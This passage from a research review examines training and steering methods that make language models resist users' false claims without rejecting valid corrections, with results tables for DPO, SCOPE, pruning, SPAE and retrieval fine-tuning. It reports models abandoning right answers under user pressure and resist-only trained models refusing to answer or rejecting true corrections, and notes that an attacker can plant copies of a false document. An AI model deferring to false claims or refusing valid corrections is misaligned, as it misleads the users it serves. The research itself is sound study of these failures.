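Resist-only training, which uses only misleading examples, made all three models adopt a partner's right answer 40 to 48 points less often. It would help Llama-3.1-8B overall only if partners who contradict the model were wrong more than 59% of the time, and the threshold for Mistral is 52%. The training would not help the 70-billion-parameter model at any error rate, because that model did worse with both right and wrong partners.

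A test of resistance alone would not have revealed these problems. In a separate test, an adversary argued for false answers over several rounds and misled the original 70-billion-parameter model 60.8% of the time. Resist-only training lowered that rate to 15.1% and balanced training lowered it to 22.7%, so a developer with only this test would choose the resist-only model. The change in accuracy after the "Are you sure?" challenge is equally misleading on its own. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but it was already low before the challenge.

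Its accuracy before any challenge had already fallen from 73.1% to 43.9%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues attribute this to training runs that settled into refusing to answer. The three runs had a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so the average describes a typical run poorly. The drop was more consistent on Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell by nearly 30 points with a standard deviation of only 3.7.

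Balanced training mostly avoided making models reject valid corrections. The largest model adopted 68.7% of them, up from 61.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B adopted about as many as before. Mistral's adoption rate fell by 6.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. On plain questions, balanced training left the largest model's accuracy unchanged but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 6.9 points and Mistral's by 3.5. Using equal numbers of the two kinds of pair evidently doesn't protect a small model from every side effect of further training.

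Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted with 96% accuracy whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would give way to its partner. Nearly all of that accuracy came from two numbers, the probabilities Llama assigned to its own answer and to its partner's. How confidently the partner spoke made no significant difference.

Choosing the more plausible answer is close to the ideal policy when the model has no other information, but it doesn't account for how reliable the source is. It should work well for trivia, since most of the right answers probably appeared in the model's original training data and the model can recognize them. These experiments don't test user corrections about recent events or obscure facts, which would seem implausible to the model even when they are right.

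The balanced model was also a better debate partner. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model debate each question with the 8-billion one. With both original models, accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the stronger model answered first, because it was then the first to be exposed to its partner's argument. Balanced training of the stronger model removed most of this gap and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The resist-only version was less accurate than the smaller model and lowered that model's accuracy too. It always disagreed, and sometimes refused to answer.

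### Fewer corrections than misleading examples

Valid corrections may not need to make up half of the training set. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,750 examples of misleading feedback and 1,250 of valid correction to train models that answer questions about sound recordings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reasoning for these examples. Yao and colleagues did not tell it which feedback was misleading, and kept the cases in which it rejected misleading feedback or accepted a valid correction.

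Before training, Qwen2-Audio changed 54.8% of its right answers on general listening questions when the user proposed a wrong one. Training reduced this to 35.4%, and the share of wrong answers that the model corrected when the user proposed the right one rose from 19.4% to 25.1%. After training, two other models were misled less often in all 48 combinations of model, question set and type of feedback, and their correction rates rose in 43. All five decreases occurred where the instruction presented an answer as if it were an established fact about the recording, and the largest was 3.2 points.

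Accuracy on plain questions, before any feedback, fell only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points. It dropped in eight of twelve comparisons and rose in four. These results show that a 3-to-1 mixture can work, but Yao and colleagues trained no comparison models on misleading feedback alone, so the corrections in the mixture may not be the reason it worked.

### Four versions of every training question

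Sun and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B on false hints made true hints hurt its performance instead of improving it. They designed SCOPE to prevent this. SCOPE still uses DPO but changes the training examples. Each question appears in the same four versions as in MIST: plain, with a false hint, with a true hint, and with irrelevant text.

Sun and colleagues ran each model on 5,000 questions that are not in MIST and looked for cases where a false hint led to a wrong answer. They used that response, including its reasoning, as the rejected one. The preferred response was normally the same model's correct solution to the plain question. If the model had no usable solution, they let it write one with the help of a private note, which they left out of the training prompt. This gave 1,393 questions for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. For each question, they used the same pair of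 responses with all four versions of the prompt.

For a prompt $z_b$ of type $b$, with preferred response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_b = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid z_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+\mid z_b)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid z_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-\mid z_b)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. SCOPE gives the four types equal weight:

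$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCOPE}} = \tfrac14\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{misleading}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}}\right).$$

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

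In the fuel-cost question, the right answer is 48 dollars and the false hint gives 24. If every training example contains a false hint, a model can satisfy them all by avoiding whatever answer the hint gives. That rule fails once the examples include a version with a true hint of 48, because the preferred answer is still 48.

But a model could still prefer 48 to 24 in all four versions by ignoring the hints and solving the question itself. For Qwen3-4B, 1,311 of the 1,393 preferred responses were the model's own solutions to the plain question, so in most of the training set it could find the answer without a true hint. In this respect the data resemble Wei and colleagues' filtered claims. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' dialogues reward acceptance more directly, because the model starts with a wrong answer and has to adopt its partner's.

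### Results on two small models

Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with three alternatives that help isolate the effect of balance: a prompt warning that added context may be unreliable, with no training; supervised fine-tuning on SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses; and DPO with false hints only.

The last column of the table roughly measures how much a model uses true hints. It gives the net percentage reduction in errors from adding a true hint to plain questions. For example, the original Qwen3-4B gets 5.5% of plain questions wrong and 1.9% with a true hint, a reduction of 65%.

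| Model and method | Plain | False hint | True hint | Irrelevant text | Correct-to-wrong rate | Errors removed by true hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% | 65% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% | 51% |
| Supervised, balanced data | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% | 50% |
| DPO, false hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% | 45% |
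| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% | 30% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 26% |
| Supervised, balanced data | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% | 18% |
| DPO, false hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% | −50% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% | 29% |

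SCOPE made both models much harder to mislead and did not lower any of the three clean scores. Its small gains on clean inputs are mostly within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude only that it caused no measurable loss.

If every hint is either true or false, DPO trained only on false hints breaks even on Llama-3.2-3B when 71% of hints are false, as noted above. On Qwen3-4B, it gained 18.0 points with false hints and lost 2.7 with true ones, so it breaks even when 13% are false.

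The two models also seem to have lost accuracy for different reasons. Llama's accuracy on plain questions rose slightly, so its loss came entirely from its response to true hints. Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on plain questions and by about as much on questions with true hints. A true hint still raised its accuracy by 3.7 points after the training, compared with 3.6 before, so most of its loss looks like a general decline in accuracy.

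However, Qwen answered 94.5% of plain questions correctly, so ignoring every true hint would have lowered its score by only 3.6 points. The benefit of true hints did shrink as a share of its errors, from 65% to 45%, but these shares are based on fewer than 100 wrong answers. A benchmark can hardly detect blanket resistance in a model that already does very well on it. The strongest models in Sun and colleagues' comparison got about 96% of plain questions right, so a high score with true hints would be weak evidence that they use the hints.

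Sun and colleagues also removed parts of SCOPE's training data to see which ones mattered.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Plain | False hint | True hint | Irrelevant text | Correct-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Without true hints | 93.1% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 15.7% |
| Without irrelevant text | 93.8% | 79.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% | 16.6% |
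| Without plain questions | 93.4% | 79.1% | 97.1% | 93.1% | 17.0% |
| Unmatched, random pairs | 92.4% | 72.7% | 97.7% | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| False hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |

Training without the true hints lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on questions with true hints and by slightly more, 1.9 points, on plain questions. Leaving out either of the other clean versions had similar effects. So the three seem to help in much the same way, perhaps by keeping the model close to its original behavior on ordinary prompts. Matching mattered more for resistance, since using random pairs lowered accuracy with false hints by 8 points.

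These experiments cover only Qwen3-4B, which had barely lost its ability to use true hints. Nobody tested SCOPE without its true hints on Llama-3.2-3B, where training on false hints alone did the most damage. The plain questions or the irrelevant text might have been enough to prevent this damage without the true hints.

### How far balance solves the problem

Balanced data alone did not keep models from losing accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts and preferred responses as SCOPE, yet it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 2.0 points on plain questions and 5.0 points on questions with true hints. Qwen3-4B lost 1.1 and 1.4 points. In a mix of true and false hints, the gains on false hints offset the losses on true ones when 41% of the hints are false for Llama and 7% for Qwen.

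The training objective could explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a particular solution, usually one it wrote without a hint, and this may teach it to write as if hints were absent. DPO only has to make the preferred response more likely relative to the misled one, so the model can keep more of its existing behavior. This is a guess, but it fits the last column of the main table, where supervised fine-tuning reduced the use of true hints on both models and SCOPE hardly changed it.

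A plain warning in the prompt did nearly as well as SCOPE against false hints, with accuracy 0.5 points lower on Qwen and 1.1 points lower on Llama. SCOPE's advantage was larger on clean inputs, where it beat the warning by 2.2 and 3.0 points on plain questions and by 1.6 and 2.8 points with true hints. The warning is a reasonable second choice for a developer who doesn't want to retrain a model.

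All of SCOPE's results come from a single training run per method and model. Sun and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling the test questions, which does not capture how much another run might differ, and some of the margins for the rival methods are only approximate. The dialogue experiments show that runs can differ a lot. But in those experiments, resist-only training also made three models reject right answers on average over three runs each, so Llama's collapse with true hints is unlikely to be an accident, though its exact size is much less certain.

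It is also unclear whether the results carry over to larger models. SCOPE's two models have 3 and 4 billion parameters. In the dialogue experiments, the two small models lost some accuracy on plain questions after balanced training, while the 70-billion-parameter model lost none. This suggests that larger models may lose less accuracy from such training, but three models are weak evidence for a trend.

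Outside its own benchmark, SCOPE seems to do little to stop models from following users' false beliefs. On 300 questions from an existing sycophancy test, Qwen3-4B followed the user's mistaken belief 18.0% of the time both before and after the training, while Llama-3.2-3B's rate went from 14.3% to 14.0%. Both models improved on arithmetic problems with distracting or altered text. But DPO with false hints alone improved Llama almost as much on the problems with distracting text, so balancing false hints with correct ones can explain little of that gain.

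Even on MIST, false hints overturned 16.3% of the answers that the SCOPE-trained Qwen got right on its own, and 20.6% of Llama's. Official-looking hints remained the most harmful to Qwen. A false answer key overturned 60.9% of its right answers before the training and 30.4% afterwards. These errors were avoidable even if true and false hints look alike, because the questions contain everything needed to work out the answer.

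The filter that deletes everything except the question is a useful baseline for judging how much selective trust a model has learned. The SCOPE-trained Qwen would score 95.0% in all four conditions with the filter, but averages 92.0% without it. For Llama, the figures are 72.0% and 71.7%. Neither model gains accuracy from reading the hints when the four conditions are equally common, even after training designed to teach it which hints to trust.

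SCOPE did widen the range of situations in which keeping hints is better than deleting them. Suppose again that every hint is either true or false. For the original Qwen, deletion is better once more than 10% of hints are false, and SCOPE raises that threshold to 18%. For Llama, the threshold rises from 37% to 47%. Deletion does so well here because MIST contains only questions that a model can answer without help. When a model needs facts from a document, deleting the document also removes the answer.

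## Deference to users and learning from context share internal machinery

Training against false hints may weaken a model's response to true ones because the same parts of the network handle both. Shapira and colleagues tested this idea by comparing how models respond to a claim from a user and to the same claim from other sources. They also deleted the weights that support deference to users and measured what else changed.

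### The same wrong claim from different sources

The behavioral tests used multiple-choice exam questions and four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option, always the one that another model had selected as most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources. In another version, a lookup tool returned the wrong answer.

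Credible sources such as experts and textbooks changed the models' answers far more often than users did, and users changed them more often than acquaintances did. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A user reporting a tool's result influenced most models almost as much as the tool itself. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

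This suggests that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to seek the user's approval because human raters reward agreement. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases.

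The models could say who would receive the answer, and they used that information in a side task where the best choice depended on it, so they had not simply ignored these instructions. The test is evidence against the idea that models flatter users only when users are watching. But it can't rule out that training for approval creates a habit of agreeing that persists when nobody is watching.

### Models that defer less also update less

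Shapira and colleagues then added questions that a model had answered wrongly, each paired with a claim that gave the right answer, so that these made up half of the test. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 is good at telling true claims from false ones. On this mixture, a model that accepted every true claim and no false one would score 50%. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the true claims from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones.

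Opus 5 might also just be more confident in its answers, so Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself under several mitigations. They used two system prompts against excessive agreement with users and, on two open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal activations. The prompts mentioned only users, but the models deferred less to users and were also less likely to adopt answers from credible sources. The two declines correlated at 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across the open ones. None of these mitigations involved training, so the correlations do not show that training must have the same effect.

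Some of the mitigations also lowered accuracy on questions that came with no user claim. One prompt told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to check whether a user's claim was correct. That prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad set of exam questions from 57.0% to 35.9%, and on trivia from 62.4% to 37.2%. Steering reduced the trivia score to 21.6%.

### Deleting the weights that support deference

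The pruning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases in which a user's unsupported opinion or doubt had made it abandon a correct answer. They also collected 512 ordinary questions and instructions to identify weights that the model needed for other tasks.

Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on a response, which rises as the response becomes less likely. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately $-w\,\partial \ell/\partial w$. Each weight gets two scores:

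$$S_{\text{prune}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{deference}}\left[-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right], \qquad S_{\text{preserve}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\left|w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right|\right].$$

Deleting a weight with a high pruning score should make deferential answers less likely, while deleting one with a high preservation score would disturb ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores. From the rest, they deleted the 1,000 with the highest pruning scores, about one weight in ten million.

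After pruning, Llama changed 37.5% of its correct answers on new questions with the same kinds of user influence, down from 57.4%. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect.

General abilities changed much less. Llama's score on the broad exam questions went from 57.0% to 57.7%, and its trivia score from 62.4% to 61.6%. Its largest loss on the accuracy benchmarks was 3.2 points, on a set of science questions. Qwen lost 3.6 points on the exam questions and 3.7 on a programming test. Both models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so pruning had not damaged their general ability to learn from context.

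It did weaken their response to claims, including true ones. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it named, where the log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$.

| Claim added to the question | Llama, before → after pruning | Qwen, before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
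| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

On Llama, pruning weakened the useful behavior more than the harmful one, reducing the effect of a reliable correction by 53% and that of a user's false claim by 35%. If Llama initially gave the right answer a probability of 5%, a reliable correction would raise it to 96% before pruning (a rise of 6.14 in the log-odds) but to only 48% after pruning (a rise of 2.86). On Qwen, pruning was somewhat selective for the harmful behavior, reducing the effect of a reliable correction by 25% and that of a false claim by 42%.

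Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Of the new set's 1,000 weights, 38.8% were also in the original set on Llama and 30.2% on Qwen. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of deference, the overlap was 84.7% on Llama and 69.9% on Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%.

### What shared weights can show

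The pruning results are good evidence that crudely suppressing deference to users also impairs learning from context, but they do not prove that training cannot separate the two. Even a model that followed the ideal policy would need some way to read a claim and let it change the answer. It would presumably use much of the same machinery for claims from users and textbooks, and vary only the weight it gave them. Deleting that machinery would harm both kinds of updating, even if the intact model distinguished them well.

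The ordinary examples used in the selection procedure also contained no corrections, so nothing in the procedure protected useful updating. The overlap was less than half of that between two selections for the same behavior. Balanced preference training has already made a 70-billion-parameter model better at both resisting partners who are wrong and accepting those who are right, which would be impossible if the behaviors were inseparable. Shapira and colleagues themselves expect separating them to require targeted training.

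### Room to reason

The link between the two behaviors may also depend on how much a model writes before it answers. Lee repeated the "Are you sure?" challenge with different limits on reply length.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
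| | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, exam questions | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Longer replies greatly increased the Qwen models' corrections but changed their cave rate much less. A test with short replies would therefore make pushback look harmful to these models, although it helps them when they can reason at greater length. OLMo gained less, and its changes in accuracy were within the margin of error.

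Lee also looked for a shared signal inside the models by training a simple predictor to use a model's internal activations to predict which of its wrong first answers it would correct. With short replies, the same predictor helped identify which right answers the model would abandon, even after Lee accounted for the model's confidence. With full replies, it added nothing. Lee recorded the activations before the reply began, so the difference must come from what the model wrote afterwards.

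Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter, so their two open models could not reason before answering. The coupling they found may be weaker when models can reason first. Lee's evidence for this is limited to models of up to 8 billion parameters and a challenge that contains no information. It does not show how well a reasoning model weighs an expert against a user.

### Steering away from agreement

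*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether steering against sycophancy also makes a model disagree with users who are right. The steering direction was the average difference in Llama-3-8B's activations between disagreeing and agreeing. When prompted to act as a friend in casual conversation, the model often agreed with both sides of a question, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Across topics of this kind, it agreed 93% of the time. Steering reduced that rate by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%.

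The harm from steering was clearer with a neutral prompt. The model then endorsed the same matters of taste only 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove, but steering at half the strength still lowered its agreement with established facts from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, the same steering lowered it by only 3%.

Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different regions of the network's activation space. The steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so steering along it could not separate them. More precise methods might be able to, but these results come from one small model.

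Lee also tried steering and failed to separate the behaviors. On Qwen3-4B, steering lowered the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then steered only when a predictor judged the first answer to be right. That raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee steered with perfect knowledge of which answers were right. The main difficulty was therefore knowing when to steer. In these tests the model had to answer without reasoning, the condition in which the two behaviors are most closely linked.

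Other directions may do less harm. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models with ready-made directions for roles such as a skeptic or a judge. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), directions for doubt and scrutiny reduce sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as targeted steering does, while preserving accuracy when the user is correct.

### Suppressing opinions and amplifying evidence

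He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, act on particular words in the prompt instead of on the model's general tendency to agree. Their method, SPAE, first has the model quote the user's unsupported opinion and any relevant information in the prompt. The model then answers the original question while SPAE lowers its attention to the opinion and raises its attention to the information. If the opinion receives a share $s$ of the attention and SPAE multiplies its weight by $\alpha$, the new share is

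$$s' = \frac{\alpha s}{1-(1-\alpha)s}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting used for one of the models, a share of 20% falls to 7%.

In that model, Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE reduced the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised the rate of adopting the answer in a conflicting passage from 50.5% to 60.2%. Measured accuracy did not fall when the context was helpful. It went from 97.3% to 97.8% when the user's opinion was right, and from 94.0% to 97.8% when a passage supported the right answer. Completely masking the user's opinion reduced the adoption of wrong answers further, to 1.9%, but lowered accuracy to 92.9% when the opinion was right.

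SPAE could weaken the effect of every valid correction from a user and still pass these checks. He et al. kept only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, so no user in the test corrected a mistake. The conflicting passages were also false by design, because the benchmark tests whether a model follows supplied information. The gain of nearly 10 points in "updating" therefore means that the model took more wrong answers from passages. SPAE distinguishes opinions from documents without regard to whether their claims are true.

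In two-turn conversations, the best alternative to SPAE was a prompt that explained the difference between information and unsupported claims. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt raised the gap between how often the model followed passages and how often it followed wrong opinions from 9.0 to 39.0 points, while SPAE raised it to 56.6. Steering a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, raised the gap only to 11.3. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) had proposed this kind of steering as a more precise way to stop models from abandoning right answers.

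### Blocking irrelevant context

For irrelevant text, a few attention heads are a fairly selective target. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an example in which putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers a model's score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence suggests no other city. They looked for heads that attended to such text while contributing less to the right answer, and excluded those the model needed to retrieve answers from helpful text.

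They then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context at the position where the model produces its answer. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material on four tasks, two of which also included documents with useful evidence. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieved useful information, recovered only 31%.

Kukreja and colleagues also tested a broader intervention, replacing the output of all attention heads in the middle layers with those heads' output from a run without context. This restored 41% to 90% of the right answer's lost score, but removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from helpful context. The narrow version largely preserved that benefit, though the researchers caution that this is not guaranteed. Their main tests include no users with false beliefs, so the results do not show that targeting the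 same heads could separate sycophancy from useful updating.

### Training the two behaviors together

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, provide the most direct test of whether training can separate deference to users from learning from context. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using four sets of questions. One version of the training taught a model to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence. Another taught it to correct wrong answers when it received a supporting note, and a third combined both kinds of example.

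Training only on examples of resistance made models firmer in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also reduced their use of evidence on at least one measure. The conflict was largest for Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking questions. The share of right answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note also fell, by 53.7 points. When training also included examples of using evidence, the share of right answers abandoned still fell by 26.4 points, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 0.9 points.

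Combined training improved both behaviors in 9 of the 16 cases. Three of the seven failures involved Qwen3-8B, which already rarely deferred to users. The conflict is therefore not inevitable, even in small models, but adding the missing examples does not always remove it.

Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviors relied on many of the same neurons and attention heads, and that their steering directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 (identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones 0). This similarity is weak evidence of shared machinery. Lee measured a cosine of 0.785 between comparable directions, but withdrew the result after randomly shuffling the labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues also measured both directions against a conversation with no follow-up message, so some of the similarity may come from the presence of any second message.

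In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to judge whether worked examples in a prompt apply to the question. In one test, a user presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three examples that follow it. The model must then find the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The user's rule gives 24 newtons, but the right answer is 8.

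Li and colleagues' method, J-ICL, pairs prompts that share a question and a correct answer. The examples follow a rule that applies in one prompt and a rule that doesn't in the other. The wording around the examples indicates whether their rule applies, and the model learns only from the correct final answer. Li and colleagues compared J-ICL with MetaICL, an older method that trains only on examples whose rule applies. The reality rate below is the share of correct answers among those that match either the correct rule or the misleading one.

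| Model | Learning from valid examples: original / MetaICL / J-ICL | Reality rate with misleading examples: original / MetaICL / J-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% / 72.6% / 73.1% | 27.7% / 22.9% / 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% / 75.9% / 76.0% | 27.5% / 24.3% / 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% / 74.0% / 78.4% | 24.1% / 22.3% / 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% / 68.0% / 69.3% | 20.5% / 4.3% / 43.3% |

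Training only on valid examples made every model easier to mislead, while training only on misleading examples has the opposite effect. With J-ICL, all four models became better at learning from valid examples, and three also became harder to mislead. When Li and colleagues left out the prompts with inapplicable rules, Qwen3-8B's reality rate fell to 17.3%, below its original level.

J-ICL seems to have taught models more than to distrust certain words. When a prompt said explicitly that a rule applied, calling that rule "private" instead of "official" left 97% of the trained Qwen3-8B's answers unchanged. Even so, all four trained models followed the misleading rule more often than the correct one. The tests also use worked examples rather than a user's opinion alone, so it is unclear how well this training would carry over to sycophancy.

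## Training with noisy and false documents in retrieval systems

A model in a retrieval system would lose most of the benefit of searching if it learned to ignore the retrieved documents, but developers still have to train it to handle bad ones. How much this training lowers accuracy with good documents should depend on what is wrong with the bad ones.

### Irrelevant documents and false ones

An irrelevant document does not answer the question. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama-2-13B correctly answers that Steve Burton plays Jason on the soap opera General Hospital when it is given no documents. It answers incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage does not mention who plays Jason, so a careful reader could ignore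 it without knowing the answer and would lose nothing.

A false document gives a wrong answer to the question. If the passage stated that Gerhardt plays Jason, the model could detect the error only by comparing the passage with its own memory or with another document.

How well that comparison works depends on what else is in the prompt. The rule for weighing one source against memory extends to several. If the model's memory gives answer A a probability of $p$, each document is independently right with probability $r$, and $n_A$ documents support A while $n_B$ support the only other answer, B, then

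$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n_A-n_B}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, as before, a single document for B outweighs the model's memory. If one document supports each answer, the two cancel out and the probability of A returns to 70%, its value from memory alone. With two documents for A and one for B, the probability of A is 90%.

A false document next to a true one therefore creates a visible disagreement. A model can learn to consult its memory or count sources when documents disagree, and still follow them when they agree. A false document on its own looks just like a valid correction, so training a model to reject it must also make the model reject some valid corrections, for the reasons given in "When true and false context look alike". (Counting sources works only if their errors are independent, which an attacker can prevent by planting several copies.)

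Many bad search results fall between these two cases. A low-ranked passage is usually on the right topic and may name a plausible wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues looked at questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was low-ranked, compared with 37% when it was retrieved for another question.

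### Mixing good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, always using the correct answer as the target. They paired each question with one of three passages, chosen with equal probability: the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a random other question.

The study used 1,000 simple factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. It also used multi-step questions, about 500 from 2WikiMQA and 400 from StrategyQA. GPT-3 broke the multi-step questions into smaller ones, each of which got its own passage, again of a random type.

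They also trained one version of the model without passages and another with only top results. Comparison with the top-results version isolates the effect of the bad passages. The scores below are out of 100.

| Questions | Passage in the test | Before training | Trained without passages | Trained on top results only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Top | 41.0 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
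| | Low-ranked | 30.2 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | Random | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | Top | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | Low-ranked | 33.0 | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| | Random | 27.0 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | Top | 62.1 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| | Low-ranked | 60.4 | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| | Random | 58.4 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

The mixture improved every score over the untrained model, but much of that gain came from practice at the task. On 2WikiMQA, training without any passages raised the score from 56.0 to 64.6 when the model was tested with top results. Compared with training on top results only, the mixture raised the average score by 3.2 points when tested with random passages and changed it by 0.2 when tested with top results, which is well within the variation between training runs.

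After training on the mixture, the model scored about as well with random passages (33.8, 41.6 and 69.9) as the version trained without passages did when answering from memory (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8). So it had learned to ignore useless passages without losing the benefit of useful ones. However, none of the added passages was deliberately false, so this result covers only the easier of the two problems.

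### Filtering at the time of use

Yoran and colleagues also tried a method that does not require training the main model. The model answers once with the passage and once without it. A small second model then judges whether the passage supports the first answer. If the passage does not support it, the system uses the answer given without the passage.

With random passages on 2WikiMQA, the filter raised the untrained model's score from 27.0 to 32.0, which matched its score without retrieval. But with top results it lowered the score from 56.0 to 39.9, which removed two thirds of the benefit of retrieval. By the break-even formula, the filter is worthwhile on 2WikiMQA only if more than 76% of passages are random. On Natural Questions, it gained 1.4 points with random passages and lost 2.6 with top results, so the break-even share is 65%.

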